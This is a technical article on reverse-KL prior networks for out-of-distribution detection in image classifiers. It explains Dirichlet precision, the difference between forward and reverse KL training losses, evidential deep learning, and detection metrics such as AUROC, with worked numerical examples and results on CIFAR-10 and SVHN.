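# Reverse-KL prior networks for out-of-distribution detection: training for low precision on outliers, and the uncertainty measures used to flag them

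## Outliers, Dirichlet distributions and precision

A prior network is a neural network classifier that outputs a probability distribution over class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single set of class probabilities. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales of the University of Cambridge introduced the design in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) and gave it a new training loss in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019). Its main use is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input, or outlier, comes from a different source than the training data and may not belong to any of the classifier's classes. For example, a photograph of a shoe is an outlier for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score is above a threshold.

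Researchers define outliers differently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, include both new classes and changes in style or quality that don't affect the correct label. *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detector built from several classifiers, includes only new classes, arguing that a classifier should be able to handle a familiar object in bad light. It also separates near outliers, which differ from the training images only in class, from far outliers, which also look different and are easier to detect. Experiments on prior networks usually use a second dataset as the outliers, so they tend to mix new classes with changes in style or quality.

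### Measuring a detector

The most common metric for outlier detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ordinary input. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of outliers in the test set.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) does depend on that proportion. Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision in this setting is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers. (That is a different quantity from the precision of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a sum of parameters.) McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas side by side. Call the class to be detected "positive", let t be the score of a random positive input,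 and let FPR(t) be the share of negative inputs that score above t. Then:

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUC-PR = 1 − P(negative) × E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

The share of negatives appears only in the second line. A random score therefore has an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, points out. Suppose an evaluation uses the 26,032 test images of SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). A random score then has an AUC-PR of 72% if SVHN is the positive class and 28% if CIFAR-10 is. To interpret an AUC-PR figure, readers need to know which class was positive and how many inputs each class had.

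McDermott and colleagues find that AUROC treats all ranking mistakes alike, while AUC-PR gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. They argue that the better measure depends on what the detector is for, and reject the widespread belief that it is AUC-PR whenever positives are rare.

### Confidence on inputs of no known class

An ordinary classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_c) by the sum of all K exponentials. These probabilities sum to 1 across the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

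Low confidence is an obvious but imperfect sign of an outlier. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower on outliers than on correctly classified inputs, and proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat. They also noted that the softmax rarely spreads probability evenly, even on outliers, because it is a smooth version of a function that gives 1 to the highest-scoring class and 0 to the rest.

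Training adds to the problem because it rewards only features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It may label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane shares some feature that distinguishes the two animals, even if it looks little like either.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks, the most common type, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so the scaled input eventually stays inside one piece. From there on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier.

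The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but Hein and colleagues also took measurements on images. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on the house numbers in SVHN. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The problem persisted after the small networks of 2018. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With thresholds set the same way, scores computed from the logits missed more than 60% of outliers on average.

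### Two sources of uncertainty

A model may have low confidence on an input that is not an outlier. Data uncertainty is uncertainty about the label caused by overlapping classes or noise, and more data does not remove it. Knowledge uncertainty arises when the input is unlike the training data. It is also called epistemic or distributional uncertainty, though some writers distinguish the two.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used images to test both data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. For data uncertainty, they made digits with more than one plausible label, such as one that could be a 4 or a 9. For knowledge uncertainty, they showed the digit classifier pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly, was reliably high on the ambiguous digits. On the clothing it could be anywhere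 from low to high, and it could differ for the same picture between models trained on the same data. A detector based on this entropy would flag legitimate but ambiguous digits and miss some of the clothing.

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), show that researchers have used the word "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. More data also does not always remove knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty, although it is commonly described as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution removes it, but a single observation obtained in another way removes all of it. Outliers are a simpler example, since a digit classifier would learn nothing about shoes from a million more digits.

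### From a cloud of predictions to a Dirichlet

A single vector of probabilities cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it, but several vectors for the same input can. A deep ensemble produces them with several networks trained separately for the same task. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and runs it many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each pass so that the predictions differ slightly. Both methods measure knowledge uncertainty by how much the predictions disagree.

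A classifier's prediction over K classes is a point on the probability simplex, the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For K = 3 the simplex is a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one class and the centre gives each class a probability of one third. An ordinary classifier gives a single point for each input, while an ensemble gives several, one per network. If these points cluster tightly at the centre, the networks all give the classes nearly equal probabilities, which is data uncertainty. If the points are scattered across the triangle, the networks' predictions disagree, which suggests knowledge uncertainty.

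Ensembles are a strong alternative. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, five networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 97.7%, against 94.4% for the softmax entropy of one network. But they take five times as much computation to train and run. Dropout avoids the extra training but still needs many passes, and its results are less consistent. On the same pair of datasets, Malinin and Gales got 83.7% in 2018 from the disagreement among dropout predictions, less than the 90.1% they got from plain confidence. The members of an ensemble are also not guaranteed to disagree on an outlier. Li and colleagues take this objection further, arguing that unlimited ordinary data would eliminate uncertainty about the network's parameters, even though outliers would still exist.

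A prior network replaces the cloud with a formula. In one pass it outputs K positive numbers, α_1 to α_K, the concentration parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the simplex. Its density at the point π = (π_1, …, π_K) is

Dir(π; α) = Γ(α_0) / [Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)] × π_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × π_K^(α_K − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, and α_0, the sum of all the α_c, is the precision. The network's prediction for class c is the mean probability m_c = α_c/α_0. The variance of that class's probability is m_c(1 − m_c)/(α_0 + 1), so with the mean held fixed, a higher precision gives a more concentrated Dirichlet.

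Three shapes matter most, and for K = 3 a few numbers show how they relate.

| Shape | α | Precision | Mean | Standard deviation of π_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated at a corner | (97, 1, 1) | 99 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 |
| Concentrated at the centre | (33, 33, 33) | 99 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.05 |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.24 |

The corner shape is the desired output for a clear image of a known class, and the centre shape for an ambiguous one. The flat Dirichlet, under which all probability vectors are equally likely, is the desired output for an outlier. The centre shape and the flat Dirichlet differ only in precision. Their means are the same, so an ordinary classifier would give the same answer for both. Precision can be lower than that of the flat Dirichlet. With α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it is 0.3, and the density concentrates along the edges and in the corners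 of the triangle.

In their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) compare an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout model with 50 passes and one network with a Dirichlet output on a classic dataset of three iris species. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network put its density between those two classes, and most of the other models' predictions fell there too. At a point far from all the data, the Dirichlet was almost flat, while the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species. The comparison uses three hand-picked test points on a toy problem, so it illustrates the aim but proves little more. Ulmer and colleagues warn that the textbook shapes are idealised and that ordinary training does not encourage a network to produce them.

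### Why ordinary training leaves the precision free

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Take any softmax classifier and set α_c = exp(z_c). The mean of the resulting Dirichlet is

α_c/α_0 = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

which is exactly the softmax. Every softmax classifier can therefore pass for a network that outputs a Dirichlet and reports only its mean.

Adding a constant b to every logit multiplies each α_c, and therefore α_0, by exp(b), so the ratio α_c/α_0 stays the same. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give α = (7.4, 2.7, 1.0), a precision of 11.1 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With b = 3, the logits become (5, 4, 3) and the precision rises to 223, but the probabilities don't change. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it has the same value in both cases and cannot favour one precision over the other.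 Malinin and Gales call the precision "degenerate" under such training.

The precision α_0 can help detect outliers even when the loss does not determine it. Its logarithm is, apart from the sign, the energy score of a softmax network, and in experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues this score detected SVHN about as well as softmax entropy did, with an AUROC of 94.6%. Controlling the precision requires a loss with a target for the entire distribution. The target is a sharp Dirichlet for the training data and, in the prior network approach, a flat one for a set of example outliers shown during training.

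### The two directions of KL divergence

Such a loss needs a measure of how far the predicted Dirichlet lies from its target. Prior networks use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL[p || q] = the average, over points drawn from p, of ln p − ln q

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It averages over points drawn from p alone, so swapping p and q changes the result.

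Forward KL is KL[target || model]. It averages over the regions where the target has probability mass, and the penalty becomes very large wherever the model has almost none. A model trained with it therefore spreads over every mode (peak) of the target, even if it must also cover the empty regions between them. Reverse KL is KL[model || target]. It averages over the regions where the model has mass, so it penalizes the model for putting mass where the target has little. Missing one of the target's modes is penalized much less, and the model can concentrate on a region where the target has plenty of mass.

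An example with three outcomes shows how forward and reverse KL differ. Let the target be (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), which has two peaks, and compare an even model, with one third on each outcome, to a peaked model at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Forward KL is lower for the even model (0.36, against 1.59 for the peaked one), while reverse KL is lower for the peaked model (0.63, against 0.91 for the even one). If the model can match the target exactly, both directions have their minimum at the same place. The choice matters when the target has several peaks and the model can form only one, which Malinin and Gales argued in 2019 is the case for a prior network on ambiguous inputs.

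The KL divergence between two Dirichlets has an exact formula in both directions. These formulas use the digamma function ψ(x), which is the derivative of ln Γ(x) and is close to ln x when x is large. The digamma function appears in them because the average of ln π_c under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0).

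## The first losses of 2018 and their trouble with ambiguous inputs

In 2018 two groups published losses that set a target for the entire Dirichlet, including its precision. Malinin and Gales trained on example outliers as well as ordinary data, while Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir used ordinary data alone. Both losses suit inputs with a clear label but push the precision much too low on ambiguous ones, so an ambiguous but ordinary input can resemble an outlier.

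### Three layers of uncertainty

Other researchers had already trained ordinary classifiers to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes when shown example outliers. Malinin and Gales objected that this makes outliers look like ambiguous inputs. To keep the two apart, they wrote the prediction as an average over three layers:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

Here x is the input, y its label, D the training data and θ the network's weights. The last factor, p(θ | D), expresses model uncertainty, which is doubt about the right weights given limited data. The middle factor expresses distributional uncertainty, also called knowledge uncertainty, which is the spread of the distribution over probability vectors π for given weights. The first factor expresses data uncertainty, which remains even when π is known exactly.

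The usual Bayesian account has no middle layer and treats unfamiliarity with an input as part of model uncertainty, so a detector has to infer it from disagreement between networks with different weights. Malinin and Gales gave it a separate layer so that they could train it directly. The layers still interact, since uncertainty about the weights produces uncertainty about the distribution over π, which affects the estimate of data uncertainty.

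The integral over the weights is intractable for a neural network, so Malinin and Gales replaced it with a single trained set of weights. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a single network cannot estimate model uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. Measuring that would require comparing the outputs of several prior networks.

### A sharp target and a flat one

The loss has one part for ordinary data and one for training outliers:

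L(θ) = E_ordinary[ KL[Dir(π; α̂) || Dir(π; α(x))] ] + E_outliers[ KL[Dir(π; α̃) || Dir(π; α(x))] ]

For input x, the network outputs α(x), while α̂ and α̃ are fixed targets. The target is the first argument of the KL divergence in both parts of the loss, so this is forward KL.

For outliers, every α̃_c equals 1, which gives a flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales justify this choice by the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. They apply the principle to probability vectors. If it were applied to the classes instead, it would only require each class to have a mean probability of 1/K, which is also true of a sharp Dirichlet at the centre of the simplex.

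The outlier part of the loss is zero at the flat Dirichlet and positive everywhere else. With two classes, it is 4.3 at α = (10, 10) and 1.2 at α = (0.1, 0.1). It therefore penalizes high precision on outliers most, but it also penalizes precision below that of the flat Dirichlet.

The target for ordinary data is harder to set. The researcher picks its precision (100 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN), and its mean should put all the probability on the correct class. But a mean of exactly 0 for the other classes would need concentration parameters of 0, which a Dirichlet does not allow. Values slightly above 0 are allowed but make the loss hard to minimize. The digamma function behaves like −1/x near zero, so a wrong-class concentration parameter of 0.01 with a precision of 100 gives an average log probability of about −105, and such terms dominate the loss.

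Malinin and Gales therefore smoothed the target, giving each wrong class a small probability ε and the correct class 1 − (K − 1)ε. With ten classes, a precision of 100 and ε = 0.01, the target Dirichlet parameters are 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. In their 2019 paper they set these parameters directly, to 101 for the correct class and 1 for the others.

They also added ordinary cross-entropy as an auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This helps the network pick the right class, while the KL terms control the precision.

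### Results on CIFAR-10

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Malinin and Gales took the training outliers from CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs but different classes. They tested on SVHN, LSUN (photographs of scenes) and TinyImageNet (downsized photographs from 200 classes). The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Entropy" refers to the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, and "differential entropy" to the entropy of the Dirichlet density, which is highest when the Dirichlet is flat.

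| Test outliers | Softmax, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Prior network, entropy | Prior network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

The prior network did better on all three, but was slightly less accurate (8.5% of its classifications were wrong, against 8.0% for the softmax network). It was also trained on 50,000 example outliers, while the other two models were trained on none, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of a Dirichlet output from that of the examples.

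The last two columns suggest that most of the detection performance came from the outlier examples used in training. The entropy of the mean probabilities, which any softmax classifier can supply, detected outliers almost as well as differential entropy. Malinin and Gales explain that the classes of CIFAR-10 are distinct, so the dataset has little data uncertainty for the Dirichlet to separate out. That is reasonable, but it also means that the experiment barely tested the ability to separate out data uncertainty, which set prior networks apart.

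### Evidential deep learning

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) arrived at a Dirichlet output differently, by drawing on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. In this theory, a reasoner can assign belief to particular outcomes and hold some back as "I do not know". Their method is called evidential deep learning (EDL), a name that now also covers the whole family of single-network methods.

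The network outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class, and the concentration parameters are α_c = e_c + 1. The belief in class c is e_c/α_0 and the uncertainty is u = K/α_0, so the beliefs and u sum to 1. Suppose there are ten classes, and the belief is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the rest. Then u = 0.2, the precision α_0 is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 40, which gives α = (41, 1, …, 1). With no evidence, the output is the flat Dirichlet and u = 1. Because evidence cannot be negative, the precision never falls below K.

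The main part of the loss is the expected squared error between the label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. With m_c for the mean probability of class c and y_c for the label, it equals

Σ_c [ (y_c − m_c)² + m_c(1 − m_c)/(α_0 + 1) ]

The first term rewards accurate means, and the second is the variance, which shrinks as precision rises. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses but found that they produced excessively high belief and less stable results.

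The squared error already discourages evidence for the wrong classes, because such evidence moves the means away from the label, but some of it can survive training. A large circle in a digit, for instance, is evidence for a zero, but some sixes have one too. If those sixes are rare, weakening that evidence may cost more on the zeros than it gains on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero on inputs that the network cannot classify correctly, so they added a penalty:

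λ_t × KL[Dir(π; α′) || Dir(π; 1, …, 1)]

Here α′ is the network's output with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. Because the reset removes the correct class's evidence from the penalty, the penalty "mainly discourages evidence assigned to incorrect classes" (*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, 2026). The weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could flatten the output for inputs that the network would later learn to classify.

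The penalty is already a reverse KL, a year before prior networks adopted that direction, because the model's distribution is the first argument of the divergence and the flat target is the second. This direction is natural if we read the method as approximate Bayesian inference, where the standard objective adds a divergence from the model's distribution to a prior. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the 2018 loss is a variant of that objective. But the penalty applies only to ordinary training data, and the loss has no term for outliers, so low precision on them has to come from how the network generalizes.

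Sensoy and colleagues showed letters to a network trained on digits, and they trained another network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and showed it the other five. In both tests, their networks' predictions had entropy closer to the maximum than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Their accuracy on the known classes (99.3% on digits and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes) was about the same as that of the other methods. They plotted the entropies on outliers but gave no AUROC. High entropy on outliers is not enough for a detector if ordinary inputs often have high entropy too.

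That is likely to happen with ambiguous ordinary inputs. If an input belongs equally often to either of two classes, training examples like it carry conflicting labels. Each label exempts its own class from the penalty but not the other. With the full penalty, the average loss is lowest at about α = (1.12, 1.12), a precision of 2.24, compared with 2 for the flat Dirichlet. The network therefore gives almost the output meant for "I do not know", even though it has seen plenty of such inputs.

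Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They predicted that the penalty would remove evidence wherever classes overlap, so that uncertainty would rise with classification errors. Across 90 evidential networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between recall (the share of a digit's images that the network classified correctly) and uncertainty was −0.998, compared with −0.40 for prior networks.

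On film reviews labelled positive or negative, a simple classifier given only the evidential network's precision predicted the label correctly 94% of the time, as often as the network itself. Given only a prior network's precision, it was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Davies and colleagues attribute the difference to the training outliers, because precision can then depend on something other than errors. Their evidential networks used one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues had rejected, though preliminary runs with the other losses agreed with these results.

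### Conflicting labels under forward KL

Prior networks do well in that comparison, but it uses handwritten digits, which are rarely ambiguous. The forward-KL loss does worse than the evidential loss on an input with evenly split labels. Malinin and Gales explained this fault themselves in 2019.

Write β^(c) for the target that goes with label c. Training examples that look alike but carry different labels pull the same output towards different targets, and the network can only minimize the average loss. In forward KL, the model enters only through the average of −ln(model density) over points drawn from the target. Averaging that over the labels is the same as drawing points from a mixture of the targets:

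Σ_c P(c | x) KL[Dir(π; β^(c)) || model] = KL[ Σ_c P(c | x) Dir(π; β^(c)) || model ] + constant

The sum inside the second divergence is an arithmetic mixture with a peak in the corner of every class that the labels support. The desired output for an ambiguous input is a single peak at the centre, where this mixture has almost no mass. Forward KL makes a model cover every peak, so the Dirichlet must lower its precision to reach all the corners at once. If its precision falls below that of a flat Dirichlet, its density concentrates at the edges and corners.

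The two-class case shows how far this goes. Let the targets be (101, 1) and (1, 101), with labels split evenly. By symmetry the best output has the form (a, a). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the average of ln π_1 must be the same under the model as under the mixture. That average is ψ(101) − ψ(102) = −0.01 under one target and ψ(1) − ψ(102) = −5.20 under the other, so the mixture's average is −2.60 and

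ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = −2.60

The average of ln π_1 is about −0.69, the logarithm of one half, for a Dirichlet tightly concentrated at the centre, and −1 for the flat Dirichlet. An average of −2.60 requires a Dirichlet that often puts π_1 very close to zero. The solution is a ≈ 0.21, which gives a precision of about 0.42. The flat Dirichlet, which is the target for outliers, has a precision of 2, so by precision the ambiguous ordinary input would count as more outlying than an outlier.

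An even split is not necessary for the problem to appear. Solving the same equations for other splits gives these optimal outputs:

| Share of labels for class 1 | Precision | Predicted probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 102 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

If one label in a hundred conflicts with the rest, the precision falls from 102 to 5.4. At one in ten, the precision is below that of a flat Dirichlet, and the predicted probability is 0.77 instead of 0.9. An auxiliary cross-entropy loss pulls that probability back towards 0.9. When the labels are split evenly, this loss changes nothing because the predicted probability is already correct.

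Mutual information, another measure of spread, is total uncertainty minus expected data uncertainty. It is 0.46 for the ambiguous input and 0.19 for the flat Dirichlet, so it ranks them in the wrong order, as precision does. Differential entropy ranks them correctly, with about −1.9 for the ambiguous input and 0 for the flat Dirichlet, because the ambiguous input's density is concentrated in the corners.

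Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern in trained networks. They used an artificial dataset of three heavily overlapping clusters, one per class, with training outliers in a thin shell around them. After forward-KL training, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. Estimated data uncertainty was uniform across the clusters, although it should have peaked where they overlap. Differential entropy was still low inside the data and high outside. This also explains an odd result from 2018. When Malinin and Gales added strong noise to MNIST digits, mutual information had an AUROC of 22.3%, far worse than guessing, while differential entropy still had 99.8%.

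Accuracy also suffered. In 2019 Malinin and Gales trained forward-KL networks without auxiliary losses and got error rates of 0.6% on MNIST, 5.7% on SVHN and 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5%, 4.3% and 8.0% for ordinary classifiers. They gave no forward-KL results for CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and wrote that the loss is difficult to train with on complex datasets with many classes. The 2018 network had an error rate of only 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with the help of cross-entropy, although its targets and training schedule were also different.

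The problem comes from combining forward KL with single labels. Malinin and Gales note that forward KL would be sensible if each input came with its correct Dirichlet or a sample of probability vectors from it. Ordinary datasets have neither, so in 2019 Malinin and Gales swapped the two arguments of the divergence, which turns the many-peaked target into one with a single peak.

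## The reverse-KL loss of 2019 and how it lowers precision on outliers

The 2019 loss keeps the sharp target for ordinary data and the flat target for training outliers, but swaps the arguments of the KL divergence. The swap restores high precision on ambiguous inputs and changes how strongly the loss acts on outliers whose precision is too high or too low.

### What the loss contains

For an ordinary input with label c, Malinin and Gales give the target these concentration parameters:

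β_k^(c) = β + 1 if k = c, and 1 otherwise

The number β is 100 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN. With ten classes and β = 100, the precision is 110. For a training outlier β is 0, so the target is the flat Dirichlet. The whole loss is

L(θ) = E_ordinary[ KL[Dir(π; α(x)) || Dir(π; β^(y))] ] + γ × E_outliers[ KL[Dir(π; α(x)) || Dir(π; 1, …, 1)] ]

where γ sets the weight of the outliers.

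The ordinary part is simpler than it looks. The target's density is π_c^β times a constant, because every other exponent is zero, so its logarithm is β ln π_c plus a constant. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL[Dir(α) || Dir(β^(c))] = β × E[−ln π_c] + KL[Dir(α) || Dir(1, …, 1)] + constant

with the average taken over the model's own Dirichlet. The second term is exactly the one that the loss applies to outliers. So the loss pulls every input towards the flat Dirichlet, and an ordinary input also feels a pull towards its label, β times as heavy. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, split a closely related loss in the same way. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, used the same idea to prove that the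 ordinary part is equivalent to two later losses, which other researchers had derived from Bayesian arguments.

The label term has a familiar loss inside it. For a Dirichlet, E[−ln π_c] equals ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_c), and since ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x),

E[−ln π_c] ≈ −ln m_c + (1 − m_c)/(2α_c)

where m_c is the predicted probability of the correct class. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second shrinks as α_c grows, so it rewards high precision, and the pull towards the flat Dirichlet stops the precision from growing for ever. Malinin and Gales show that the balance lies at β + K. Because the reverse-KL loss already contains cross-entropy with a weight of β, typically 100, they no longer needed the auxiliary loss of 2018.

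### One peak for conflicting labels

Under forward KL, averaging over conflicting labels produced an arithmetic mixture of targets with a peak in several corners. Under reverse KL, the target enters the loss only through the logarithm of its density. Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the densities, each raised to the power of its label's share, and the result is a geometric mixture:

Σ_c P(c | x) KL[model || Dir(π; β^(c))] = KL[model || Dir(π; β̄)] + constant, with β̄_c = 1 + β × P(c | x)

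This mixture is also a Dirichlet. The average of the log densities is β Σ_c P(c | x) ln π_c plus a constant, and exponentiating it gives a product of powers of the π_c, which is the form of a Dirichlet density. The mixture's concentration parameters are the ordinary weighted averages of the parameters for the separate labels.

A product is large only where all its factors are reasonably large. For example, consider two classes with evenly split labels and targets (101, 1) and (1, 101). At π_1 = 0.99, the first target's density is high but the second's is almost zero, and their geometric mean is about 10^−98. At the centre, both densities are tiny but equal, and the mean is about 10^−28. Rescaling the total to 1 therefore puts practically all the mass near the centre. The resulting Dirichlet is (51, 51), with a precision of 102 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for π_1.

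The constant in the equation can be large. For the even split it is 66.8, so the average loss cannot fall below that value, however well the network does. It does not depend on the network's output and so has no effect on the best one. (One referee of Malinin and Gales's paper noticed that a normalizing constant was missing from their derivation, and agreed that the argument survives.)

The same calculation for other splits of the labels shows how much the swap changes.

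| Share of labels for class 1 | Best output, reverse KL | Precision, reverse KL | Precision, forward KL | Predicted probability of class 1, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (101, 1) | 102 | 102 | 0.99 |
| 99% | (100, 2) | 102 | 5.4 | 0.98 |
| 90% | (91, 11) | 102 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50% | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The precision no longer depends on how much the labels conflict. The ambiguous input now ranks correctly by mutual information too, at 0.005 compared with 0.19 for the flat Dirichlet.

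### The pull on outliers

The density of the flat Dirichlet is the same everywhere, namely Γ(K), or (K − 1)!. The outlier term therefore depends only on the shape of the model's own distribution:

KL[Dir(α) || Dir(1, …, 1)] = −h(α) − ln Γ(K)

Here h is the differential entropy. Minimizing the outlier term is the same as maximizing the differential entropy. Written out, the term is

ln Γ(α_0) − Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(K) + Σ_c (α_c − 1)(ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0))

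Sensoy and colleagues used the same formula in 2018 for their penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. Its derivative with respect to one concentration parameter is

(α_c − 1)ψ′(α_c) − (α_0 − K)ψ′(α_0)

where ψ′, the trigamma function, is the derivative of ψ. It is always positive, close to 1/x for large x and close to 1/x² near zero. Both parts of the derivative vanish when every α_c is 1.

The behaviour is easiest to see when all the parameters equal a. The table gives the outlier term for three classes and its slope with respect to the logarithm of the precision. In a network with α_c = exp(z_c), adding 1 to every logit raises that logarithm by 1. Training lowers the precision when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

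| α | Precision | Outlier term | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | 3.83 | 0.99 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.47 | −1.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 12.3 | −17.5 |

The term is zero at precision K and positive on both sides. When a is large, the term grows like ((K − 1)/2) ln a, so each halving of a high precision lowers the term by about the same amount, 0.69 for three classes. As a approaches zero, the term grows much more steeply, like (K − 1)/a.

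During training, the outlier term mostly lowers precision that is too high. Ordinary data pushes the precision towards β + K, and a network that has not yet learned to distinguish outliers from ordinary data gives them similarly high values. The loss rises steeply when the precision drops below K, which keeps it from falling much further.

Forward KL has the opposite imbalance. For two classes, its outlier term was 4.3 at (10, 10) and 1.2 at (0.1, 0.1), whereas the reverse-KL term is 0.80 and 6.3. Reverse KL averages over the regions where the model's Dirichlet has mass. The flat target has the same density everywhere, so the penalty for a Dirichlet at the centre rises slowly as it sharpens. At very low precision, the Dirichlet's density becomes infinite at the edges and corners while the target's stays finite, so the penalty rises faster as precision falls.

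The outlier term depends on the shape of the Dirichlet as well as its precision. With three classes and a precision of 99, the term is 2.73 for the centre shape (33, 33, 33) and 6.50 for the corner shape (97, 1, 1). At the same precision, an outlier therefore adds more to the loss if the network confidently assigns it to one class than if it gives every class an equal probability. In the corner case, training lowers the largest logit and raises the other two, each about half as fast, which both evens out the class probabilities and lowers the precision.

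The loss's gentle slope on outliers may explain why Malinin and Gales gave them more weight under reverse KL. On SVHN they set the outlier weight γ to 1 for forward KL and 10 for reverse KL. With ten classes and β = 100, the worst error on an ordinary image is a flat output, which gives a gradient of about 154 on the correct logit. The worst error on an outlier is the output meant for an ordinary image, which gives a gradient of only about 8 on the largest logit. With γ = 1, the first gradient would be almost twenty times as large as the second. A referee asked how they had chosen γ, but the published paper lists values without giving a rule.

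### The output of an ideal network

So far the two parts of the loss have acted on separate inputs. In reality the same input, or a very similar one, could come from either source. Let p_in(x) be the density of ordinary inputs at x and p_out(x) the density of training outliers. At x, the pull towards the flat Dirichlet then has a total weight of p_in + γ p_out, and the pull towards the labels has a weight of β p_in. Dividing both by p_in + γ p_out leaves the ordinary loss with β replaced by β × w(x), where

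w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + γ p_out(x)]

The best output at x is therefore

α_c = 1 + β × w(x) × p(c | x), and so α_0 = K + β × w(x)

This formula follows directly from Malinin and Gales's equations, though they do not state it. They say only that the concentration parameters are interpolated near the boundary between the two sources, to a degree that depends on γ. Shen and colleagues prove the case without outliers, where w = 1.

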